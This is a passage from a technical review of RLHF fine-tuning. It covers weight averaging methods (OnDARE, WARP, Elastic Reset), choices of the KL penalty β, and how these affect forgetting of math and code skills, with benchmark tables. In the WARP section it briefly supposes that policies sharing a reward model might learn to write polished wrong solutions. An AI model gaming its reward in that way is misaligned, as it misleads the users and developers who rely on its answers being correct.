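The best evidence of recovery comes from Qwen1.5-7B's code scores. Linear merging reversed the 3.6-point drop on MBPP described earlier, bringing the score back to 32.2%. The merged model also kept most of DPO's improvement on HumanEval, scoring 21.1% compared with 19.3% before DPO and 21.3% after it. On CodeApex it scored 27.4%, higher than either of the models that were merged (24.4% and 22.3%). DARE and TIES also raised the average code score. Tuning β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, had barely raised the MBPP score, so in this case averaging recovered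 accuracy that adjusting the penalty didn't. However, this result comes from only one model, and the MBPP change is less than twice the test's sampling error of about two points.

The drop in chat scores that Lu and colleagues describe occurred on the two Qwen models but not on Llama. On both Qwen models, linear merging lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score below its pre-DPO level, so an averaged model can perform worse than both of the models it combines, as well as better than both. Lu and colleagues searched five merging weights and three densities (the share of each weight change that a method keeps) to give these methods a fair chance, but they don't state which merging weights produced the scores, so the results can't be used to test the recommended α of 0.2.

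### Merging at every step

A single merge can only choose a point between two finished models. Lu and colleagues wanted to influence where training ended up, so they built merging into the optimiser. Their OnDARE method updates the weights by

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + (1 − α) · F(Δθ) + α · F(τ)

Δθ is the update the ordinary optimiser would have made. τ is the total change made by supervised fine-tuning, calculated as the SFT model's weights minus the pretrained model's. F keeps each entry with probability p and sets the others to zero. A related method, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead, and where Δθ and τ have opposite signs, it uses the larger one.

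α has a different meaning here, where a larger value gives more weight to the SFT direction and less to the new update. Training starts at the SFT model, and each step adds a little more of the change that produced that model, whereas averaging pulls the policy back toward it. Lu and colleagues hope this keeps the policy improving in a direction that had already proved useful in supervised training.

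The best α in the analysis was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 steps would add at most 0.05% of the original SFT change. Such a small addition seems unlikely to matter much, and some of the benefit may come from randomly dropping updates. Training stayed stable even when the optimiser dropped 99.95% of them. But ChildTuning, which drops updates without adding the SFT direction, had lower benchmark averages than OnDARE on all three models, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Either the small addition does help, or OnDARE gained from having another setting to tune.

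OnDARE improved both chat scores on all three models, avoiding the drop seen with one-off merging. It also raised the overall benchmark average by 0.5 to 1.3 points over AdamW, but math and code contributed little to that rise. Compared with AdamW, OnDARE lowered the smaller Qwen model's math score by 1.3 points and left the other two models' math scores almost unchanged. Code scores rose by 0.8 points on Qwen1.5-7B but fell by 0.6 and 1.3 on the other two models. Llama's largest gain, 6.6 points, was on a test of whether the model answers in a single language.

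Merging less often, every 5 to 200 steps, lowered MT-Bench scores considerably but had a smaller effect on the benchmark average. Frequent merging therefore seems to help chat quality more than it prevents forgetting. Frequent merging also worked well with a weak KL penalty. At β = 0.001, where ordinary DPO had damaged chat quality, OnTIES kept MT-Bench above 6.9. However, the gains depended on the training method. With IPO, a variant of DPO, OnDARE lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0, and OnTIES lowered it to 57.3. The optimiser also has to keep τ, an extra full set of weights, in memory.

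### WARP

Ramé and colleagues combine three kinds of averaging in a method called WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies). They tested it on Gemma 7B with conversation prompts and a large reward model.

1. During training, the KL penalty measures drift from a moving average of the policy instead of from the fixed SFT model.
2. After two or more separate runs from the same starting model, WARP merges the resulting policies.
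3. WARP then averages the merged policy with the starting model, usually keeping 30% of the change. The result is the starting model for the next round.

The moving reference in the first stage lets the reward keep rising. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. The moving reference gave a better trade-off between reward and KL, but it can't limit the total drift, so the third stage has to limit it.

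The second stage uses spherical interpolation. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the weight changes from two runs and Ω is the angle between them, an equal mix is

θ_merged = θ_start + [ sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω ] · (δ₁ + δ₂)

The two changes were almost perpendicular, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. At 90 degrees, the formula multiplies each change by 0.71, so the merged change is as long as each original. Ordinary averaging multiplies each by 0.5, which makes the merged change 29% shorter and leaves the model closer to its starting weights.

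Merging preserves weight changes that the two runs share better than changes specific to one run. Spherical interpolation makes the shared part 1.41 times as large as in a single run, while ordinary averaging leaves it the same size. This fits Ramé and colleagues' observation that spherical interpolation raised the reward and slightly increased KL, while ordinary averaging reduced KL and affected the reward less. But the runs also share a reward model, and if both learned from it to write polished wrong solutions, spherical interpolation would strengthen that habit too.

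The benchmark comparison is between the model from WARP's third round and Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's chat release. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| HumanEval | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The 11-point gain on GSM8K is far outside the test's sampling error, while the HumanEval gain amounts to five problems. A policy trained on chat prompts with heavy averaging can therefore be strong at math, but these results don't show that averaging was the cause. Gemma 7B 1.1 came from a separate training process, and Ramé and colleagues give no benchmark scores for WARP's own SFT model or for an ordinary RLHF run from it. WARP may have preserved skills its starting model already had, or training against the reward model may have led the policy to reason more carefully.

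Their preference tests do include an ordinary run with a moving reference. It scored 0.07 against Mixtral 8x7B, where a score above zero means judges preferred the policy. WARP scored 0.13 after its first round and 0.18 after its third, then stopped improving. This comparison isolates the effect of merging better, but it measures preference, not accuracy. WARP also used about five times as much training, with 46,000 steps for three rounds of two policies each, compared with 9,000 for a single run.

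### Elastic Reset and moving averages

A developer can also return to earlier weights several times during a run. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a moving average of the policy as it trains. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this average replaces the policy after every R steps and then restarts from the initial model.

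The effect of a reset depends on how often resets happen. Suppose the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step. After 100 steps, the initial weights still make up 37% of the average, so a reset moves the policy a long way back toward them. After 500 steps, their share is below 1%, and a reset mostly discards about the last 100 steps of progress. Because the policy returns to an average rather than to the initial model, it can recover its reward quickly.

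Noukhovitch and colleagues report that their method achieved higher reward with less drift than standard methods in the same number of steps. They tested it on a small translation task, on writing positive film reviews, and on a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, but not on math or code benchmarks. When Lin and colleagues compared methods, simple averaging at the end of training did better than a moving average based on this work.

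A plain moving average, which averages the weights at each step without the resets, did not protect math accuracy in Lu and colleagues' experiments either. Math scores ended 2.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points below AdamW's on the three models, while code scores changed by half a point or less. Most of Llama's decline came from six problems in Math401, but math scores fell on all three models, as they had with one-off merging.

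Researchers still use moving averages in chat training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward learned from preferences, and uses a penalty to keep it close to a moving average of its own weights. The penalty is KL(π_average ‖ π), summed over the tokens of an answer. This reverses the usual direction, so it would penalize the model more for making a correct solution unlikely, but only while the moving average still gives that solution.

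### Finding a ratio for math and code

Once a developer has both sets of weights, testing α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 takes nine rounds of evaluation and no training. Scoring the SFT and RLHF models first is worthwhile. If the RLHF model is already better at math than the SFT model, as all three RLHF models were in Lu and colleagues' runs, there is little reason to expect averaging to help with math, though it may still help with code.

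The best ratio can differ between skills. DPO raised Qwen1.5-7B's math accuracy but lowered its accuracy on MBPP, so a ratio chosen for MBPP alone would probably lose some of the math gain. The earlier method for choosing a checkpoint also works for ratios, by setting minimum scores for math and code before comparing chat scores. If no ratio meets both minimums, the SFT model may already have lost accuracy, and averaging with it can't be expected to repair that loss.

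## Why do recipes with checkable answers often drop the penalty, and what then limits forgetting?

Weight averaging, replay and the KL penalty all keep a policy close to an earlier model but reduce the reward somewhat. This makes sense when the reward comes from a chat reward model, which may score wrong answers above correct ones. A checkable reward rises only when more answers match the known result or pass their unit tests. Drift that raises this reward therefore usually raises accuracy too, and penalizing it can slow learning. For this reason, many recipes for math and code use a very small β or no penalty.

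Dropping the KL penalty also removes a limit on forgetting. Forgetting still seems to be partly limited, because a policy that learns from its own answers tends to stay fairly close to the starting model. Most of the evidence for this comes from training with checkable rewards, and it is much less clear that the same protection holds with a chat reward model.

### What a small penalty costs in theory

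Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy solves a problem with probability p. Under the best possible policy, π*, the accuracy is

p · exp(1/β) / [ p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ]

The table gives the result for a hard problem and a very hard one.

| β | Accuracy if the reference is right 10% of the time | Accuracy if the reference is right 0.1% of the time |
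|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99% | over 99% |

A β of 0.5 severely hurts performance, which is consistent with the earlier Qwen2.5-Math runs, where the versions of the penalty that worked lowered scores by about ten points. When β is below 0.05, the formula predicts almost no loss, even on problems that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts.

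The formula assumes that the policy learns to answer correctly with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference. *RL's Razor* proves that this minimum, for a policy that is always right, is −log p, or 2.3 nats for the hard problem. At β = 0.05 the resulting penalty is 0.12, which is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Real training may produce a larger divergence. The 1,000-token solution in the earlier example incurred a penalty of 1.0 at this β, which would cancel the reward completely. A small β should therefore matter least when training only makes a model more reliable at what it already does, and most when accuracy depends on long solutions of a kind the reference rarely produces.

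### What happened when developers changed β

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used GRPO to train models on problems with known answers. Their main runs used β = 0.01, and they repeated the training at 0.001 and 0.05 as a check. They don't name the model used in the check, but its scores match those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the table lists the two together.

| β | GSM8K | MATH |
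|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.4 | 68.8 |
| 0.05 | 91.2 | 73.7 |
| 0.01 | 91.7 | 74.0 |
| 0.001 | 90.6 | 73.7 |

A fiftyfold change in β shifted GSM8K accuracy by less than a point and left MATH accuracy unchanged. The differences are too small to rank the three values of β. Chen and colleagues averaged ten rounds of sampled answers, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between training runs. They also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, so a late decline at a small β would not appear in these figures.

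They ran the same check while training directly on the test problems. At β = 0.001, this raised the MATH score from 73.7% to 74.9%, and at 0.05 only to 73.9%. The looser penalty may have let the model fit particular problems slightly better, but a one-point gap is weak evidence.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the penalty from some runs. They trained three Qwen2.5 base models on MATH problems and used GSM8K to test a related skill that the training did not cover. In the runs with a penalty, they left β at their training library's default value.

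| Parameters | MATH: before / penalty / none | GSM8K: before / penalty / none | Training hours: penalty / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.6 / 27.2 / 31.4 | 30.3 / 31.1 / 34.0 | 6.6 / 5.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.0 / 54.0 / 56.8 | 58.8 / 58.8 / 62.1 | 12.8 / 10.3 |
| 3 billion | 58.8 / 64.6 / 66.4 | 66.0 / 64.6 / 60.0 | 22.6 / 17.6 |

All three models scored higher on MATH without the penalty, though no single gain is convincing because the 500-problem test had a sampling error of about two points. Training was also 14–22% faster, partly because the models wrote shorter solutions.

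The largest model's GSM8K score is the exception. Without the penalty, it fell to 60.0%, six points below the untrained model and far outside the sampling error of about 1.3 points. The same run had the best MATH score in the table. This would be expected if the penalty had been protecting a related skill, and it happened even though the reward was correct. The two smaller models improved on GSM8K when the penalty was removed, so this one run out of three shows that the loss can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

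Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, compared two much smaller coefficients. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, competition papers of 30 problems each, β = 0.0001 gave higher accuracy than 0.001. They refresh the reference during training, so their penalty covers only recent drift and their coefficients aren't directly comparable to Chen and colleagues'. The policy also wrote longer solutions at the smaller β, which would fit the idea that a penalty discourages long new reasoning. But Huang and colleagues saw solutions get shorter when they removed the penalty, so length doesn't explain both results. They suggest that models write more to compensate for the penalty.

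Some comparisons may not test what they appear to. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's penalty leaves out a correction when the answers come from an older version of the policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to give an answer as the version that produced it, that answer should count double in the KL estimate, but GRPO counts it once. Because of this omission and the biased gradients discussed earlier, a GRPO run with a KL penalty may follow a somewhat different objective from the stated one.

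### Variety of solutions

Accuracy on a single attempt can stay level while the policy loses other ways of solving a problem. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could observe this directly because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on math data in recognisable formats. Solutions were short Python functions in one dataset, code between special tags in another, and ordinary prose in a third. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, rewarding correct answers with 1 and all others with 0.

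Within the first pass over the problems, the small models usually came to use only one format, and most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time. With β = 0.001, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell towards the end of training. Setting β to zero gave similar results. With β = 0.01, the model still wrote most solutions in the Python format but some in prose. Its accuracy on one attempt was about the same as before, and the share solved within 64 attempts held steady.

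So the tenfold stronger penalty did not lower scores on a single-attempt benchmark, and it preserved variety in the model's answers, which such a benchmark doesn't measure. That variety matters if developers plan to vote over many samples, or to train the model further on varied attempts. It also matters for chat, since a model that answers every word problem with a Python function is less useful to a student who wants an explanation. But the effect was not reliable. With GRPO instead of PPO, the policy converged on the Python format even at β = 0.01.

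A correct reward didn't always lead to the best format either. For one run, Zhao and colleagues doubled the tagged code in pretraining compared with a run that had ended well. The small model settled on the tagged-code format, although its Python solutions had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy dropped. The researchers treat this as a failure of the training method. In most of their runs, the model settled on its most accurate format.

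### Current recipes

The published KL coefficients are all small, and several are zero. Zhao and colleagues used 0.001 by default, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.0001 with a refreshed reference model. *Terminal-RSI* (October 2026), a recipe for command-line agents, uses clipped PPO with no KL term. It gives the formula for π* but notes that the formula does not describe its own training. Lambert found the same practice in many recipes with checkable answers.

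Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and time that a frozen reference takes. Zhang and colleagues get most of this saving while keeping a penalty. They measure drift from the policy that generated the samples and store its log-probabilities with the answers, so only one model needs to stay in memory.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk formally. With β = 0, the objective is just the expected reward and does not depend on the original model. Every policy that always answers correctly is then equally good, whether it has kept its other skills or lost them all. If such a policy does keep them, that must be because of how training changes the weights.

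### When training collapses without a penalty

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) gives the clearest case of training that needed a penalty. Small transformers learned to reverse sequences of binary tokens. They received a reward only if the whole output was correct, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each sequence.

| Sequence length | Error with the penalty | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
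| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |

A random guess at seven tokens is right once in 128 tries, so at the start all eight attempts fail about 94% of the time. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from the rewards in a group of eight failures, but the penalty still acts on that group. In a version with 32 attempts at eight tokens, Kaddour excluded every group with identical rewards from the loss, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour's explanation is that a few lucky groups push the policy a long way, and the penalty on the other groups then pulls it back towards the version that produced the samples.

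That penalty measures drift from the latest sampling policy, not from a fixed model, so like PPO's clipping it limits the size of each update but not the total drift. The result therefore supports using the penalty to keep training stable on hard problems where most attempts fail, but it is not evidence about whether the model keeps old skills. Kaddour also trained language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on GSM8K and logic puzzles, but did not test them without the penalty.

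Penalizing drift from the original model doesn't guarantee stable training. Huang and colleagues split each batch of sampled answers into many small updates, so most updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. At three times their usual learning rate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 8.1% on GSM8K and from 48.0% to 36.0% on MATH, despite the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, described earlier, became unstable without a penalty and were stable with a well-chosen one. The age of the sampled answers, the learning rate and the penalty all affect stability, so a developer who removes the penalty has to rely more on the other two.

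### Chat and checkable rewards in one run

Some models, including Kimi K2 and those trained by Lanchantin and colleagues, learn from both kinds of reward in the same run. A single β may not suit both. Suppose the chat reward model's scores range over five points, the checkable reward is 0 or 1, and β is 0.1. In the formula for π*, the chat reward can multiply the relative probability of two answers by as much as exp(50), and the checkable reward by only exp(10), so the less reliable reward can have more influence. GRPO removes this difference in scale by rescaling the rewards within each group of answers, but the chat reward is still more likely to be wrong.

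The KL penalty is an average over prompts, so developers can use a larger β where a chat reward model scores the answers and a small β, or none, where a program checks them. This follows from the formula, but it still needs testing on math and code benchmarks. One foreseeable limit is that the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so drift allowed on math problems can also change how it writes in conversation.

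Adding prompts with checkable answers protects accuracy more directly than any choice of β. If some prompts are algebra problems with known answers, a loss of accuracy on them lowers the reward, so training pushes accuracy back up. This protects the skills in the mixture and perhaps closely related ones. But the 3-billion-parameter model that improved on MATH lost six points on GSM8K, so even a closely related skill may need its own problems in the mixture.

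### Learning from one's own answers

*RL's Razor* examines why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks, which were math problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They trained one set of models using GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and another set to imitate correct solutions. For math, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer each problem up to 16 times and kept one solution that reached the known result.

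They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the new tasks, including HumanEval for coding and others for common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. They trained dozens of models at different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning using the models from each that best combined new and old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest when the new task was math, where even a small gain came with a large loss. The comparison combines the old tests, so it does not establish that coding accuracy on its own was preserved.

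Huang and colleagues' results agree with this on math. Training to imitate solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7% for the smallest model and from 58.8% to 46.0% for the middle one, while the largest stayed at 66.0%. Reinforcement learning with the penalty kept all three within 1.4 points of where they started. Imitating human solutions did far more damage, roughly halving the two larger models' scores.

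The proposed reason is that training a policy on its own answers can only make answers it already gives more common. Suppose a model gives a correct step-by-step solution 48% of the time, a correct terse one 12% of the time and a wrong answer the other 40%. The table compares three policies that are always right.

| Trained policy | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Keeps both correct styles in their original proportions | 0.51 |
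| Always gives the step-by-step solution | 0.73 |
| Always gives the terse solution | 2.12 |

Training on a dataset of terse solutions would move the model to the last row, and training on a dataset in a style the model had never used would move it much further. A policy that samples its own answers and keeps the correct ones ends up in the first row.

*RL's Razor* proves a version of this. Keeping only the correct samples gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the current policy, and repeatedly sampling, filtering and fitting the policy to the correct samples leads to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original. The proof assumes that each round fits the samples almost exactly and that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which the researchers acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks.

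Ordinary gradient training does not satisfy the first of these assumptions. If the model stored a separate score for each of the three answers, a gradient step would raise the score of the step-by-step solution four times as much as that of the terse one, because the model samples it four times as often. The common style therefore crowds out the rare one, and training ends nearer the second row than the first. Zhao and colleagues observed a similar loss of formats. The main idea still holds, because the model stays much closer to the original than it would if it learned the terse style from someone else's solutions, but it is not guaranteed to keep the original variety.

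GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and another group suggested in 2025 that this was why it forgot less. *RL's Razor* tested this alternative explanation on the chemistry task by comparing four methods that separate the two factors.

| Method | Source of the answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy itself | Yes | Low |
| Training on the policy's own correct answers | The policy itself | No | Low |
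| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

The source of the answers caused the difference. SimPO is one of the reference-free variants of DPO described earlier, so the result also points to a risk in preference training on fixed datasets, which lacks the protection that sampling provides.

### How well drift predicts forgetting

The best-known figure from *RL's Razor*, an R² of 0.96 between forgetting and KL divergence (1 would be a perfect fit), comes from a toy experiment. A three-layer network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, using 500 images for each task. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They saved about 500 models for each training method, which would have taken far too much compute with language models.

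In the digit task, the network named a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A network that spreads its answers evenly over the five even digits can keep doing so with zero KL, whereas training it to always answer 0 produces a KL of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The researchers tried two arbitrary labellings of this kind, along with reinforcement learning, and forgetting plotted against KL followed the same curve in every case.

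They then worked out the ideal labels for supervised fine-tuning, which were always correct and changed the network's answers as little as possible. A network trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In a separate test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. The training method seems to matter only through the answers it teaches, so a developer could in principle get the same protection from a carefully chosen dataset. Nobody can calculate the ideal dataset for real math problems, but a model's own correct solutions are a reasonable approximation.

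The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, but noise may not fully explain it, because more drift sometimes went with less forgetting in the other experiment mentioned earlier.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the original model. The usual penalty uses the opposite direction, which did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, so two models at the same distance from their starting weights may have forgotten very different amounts.

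With supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost about the same amount of old skill for a given gain in the new one, although the larger models started from higher scores. Bai and colleagues had expected large models to forget less, but their evidence came from reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Does the protection extend to a chat reward?

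InstructGPT is a counterexample. Its PPO training sampled answers from the policy, but the model still lost reading accuracy, and making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger did not fully restore it. That penalty was strong enough to cut the reward sharply. If forgetting depended only on how far the model drifted on the training prompts, the scores should have recovered, except for any loss from supervised fine-tuning.

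In their rejection-sampling runs, Lin and colleagues also trained a model on its own best answers, but they selected those answers with a chat reward model. Reading and translation scores fell from the start.

The kind of reward probably accounts for part of the difference. A checkable reward has a maximum, so training on a problem stops once every attempt succeeds. A model that was already right 60% of the time can reach that point with a KL divergence from the original model of as little as 0.51 nats. A chat reward model can nearly always score one good answer slightly above another, so training keeps changing the model. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring reply. If the original model would have written that reply once in a million attempts, reaching that policy takes 13.8 nats. The proof in *RL's Razor* covers only rewards of 0 and 1, so it offers no guarantee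 for chat reward models.

Math, chemistry and tool use are also narrow tasks, and a model can improve at them without changing how it writes everything else. Chat training is meant to change tone, length and format across nearly all prompts, which may disturb more of what the model knew. Chat training may also lower some scores without much loss of skill, as seems to have happened on reading tests that expect a very short answer.

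Results on code are more encouraging. Bai and colleagues' largest model improved on HumanEval after on-policy chat training. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, coding scores held up better after PPO than after DPO, which learns from fixed answers. These results would fit with the idea that learning from the policy's own answers protects code under a chat reward too. But PPO and DPO differ in other ways, including PPO's use of a separate reward model, so the comparison can't isolate this effect. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same chat preferences with and without its own samples, and plot GSM8K and HumanEval scores against drift in each case.

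Developers who drop the penalty can still measure drift with little compute. Before training, they can have the original model answer a few hundred prompts and save the answers with their log-probabilities. Scoring the same answers under each later checkpoint gives an estimate of KL(π₀ ‖ π), without keeping the reference model in memory or sampling new answers. If the saved set includes correct math solutions and working programs, developers can also see when the policy has made them much less likely, which chat prompts alone would not reveal. A sharp rise in the estimate is a good reason to run the full benchmarks early, but they are still needed when it is low, because an average can stay low even when the policy gets a decisive token wrong.
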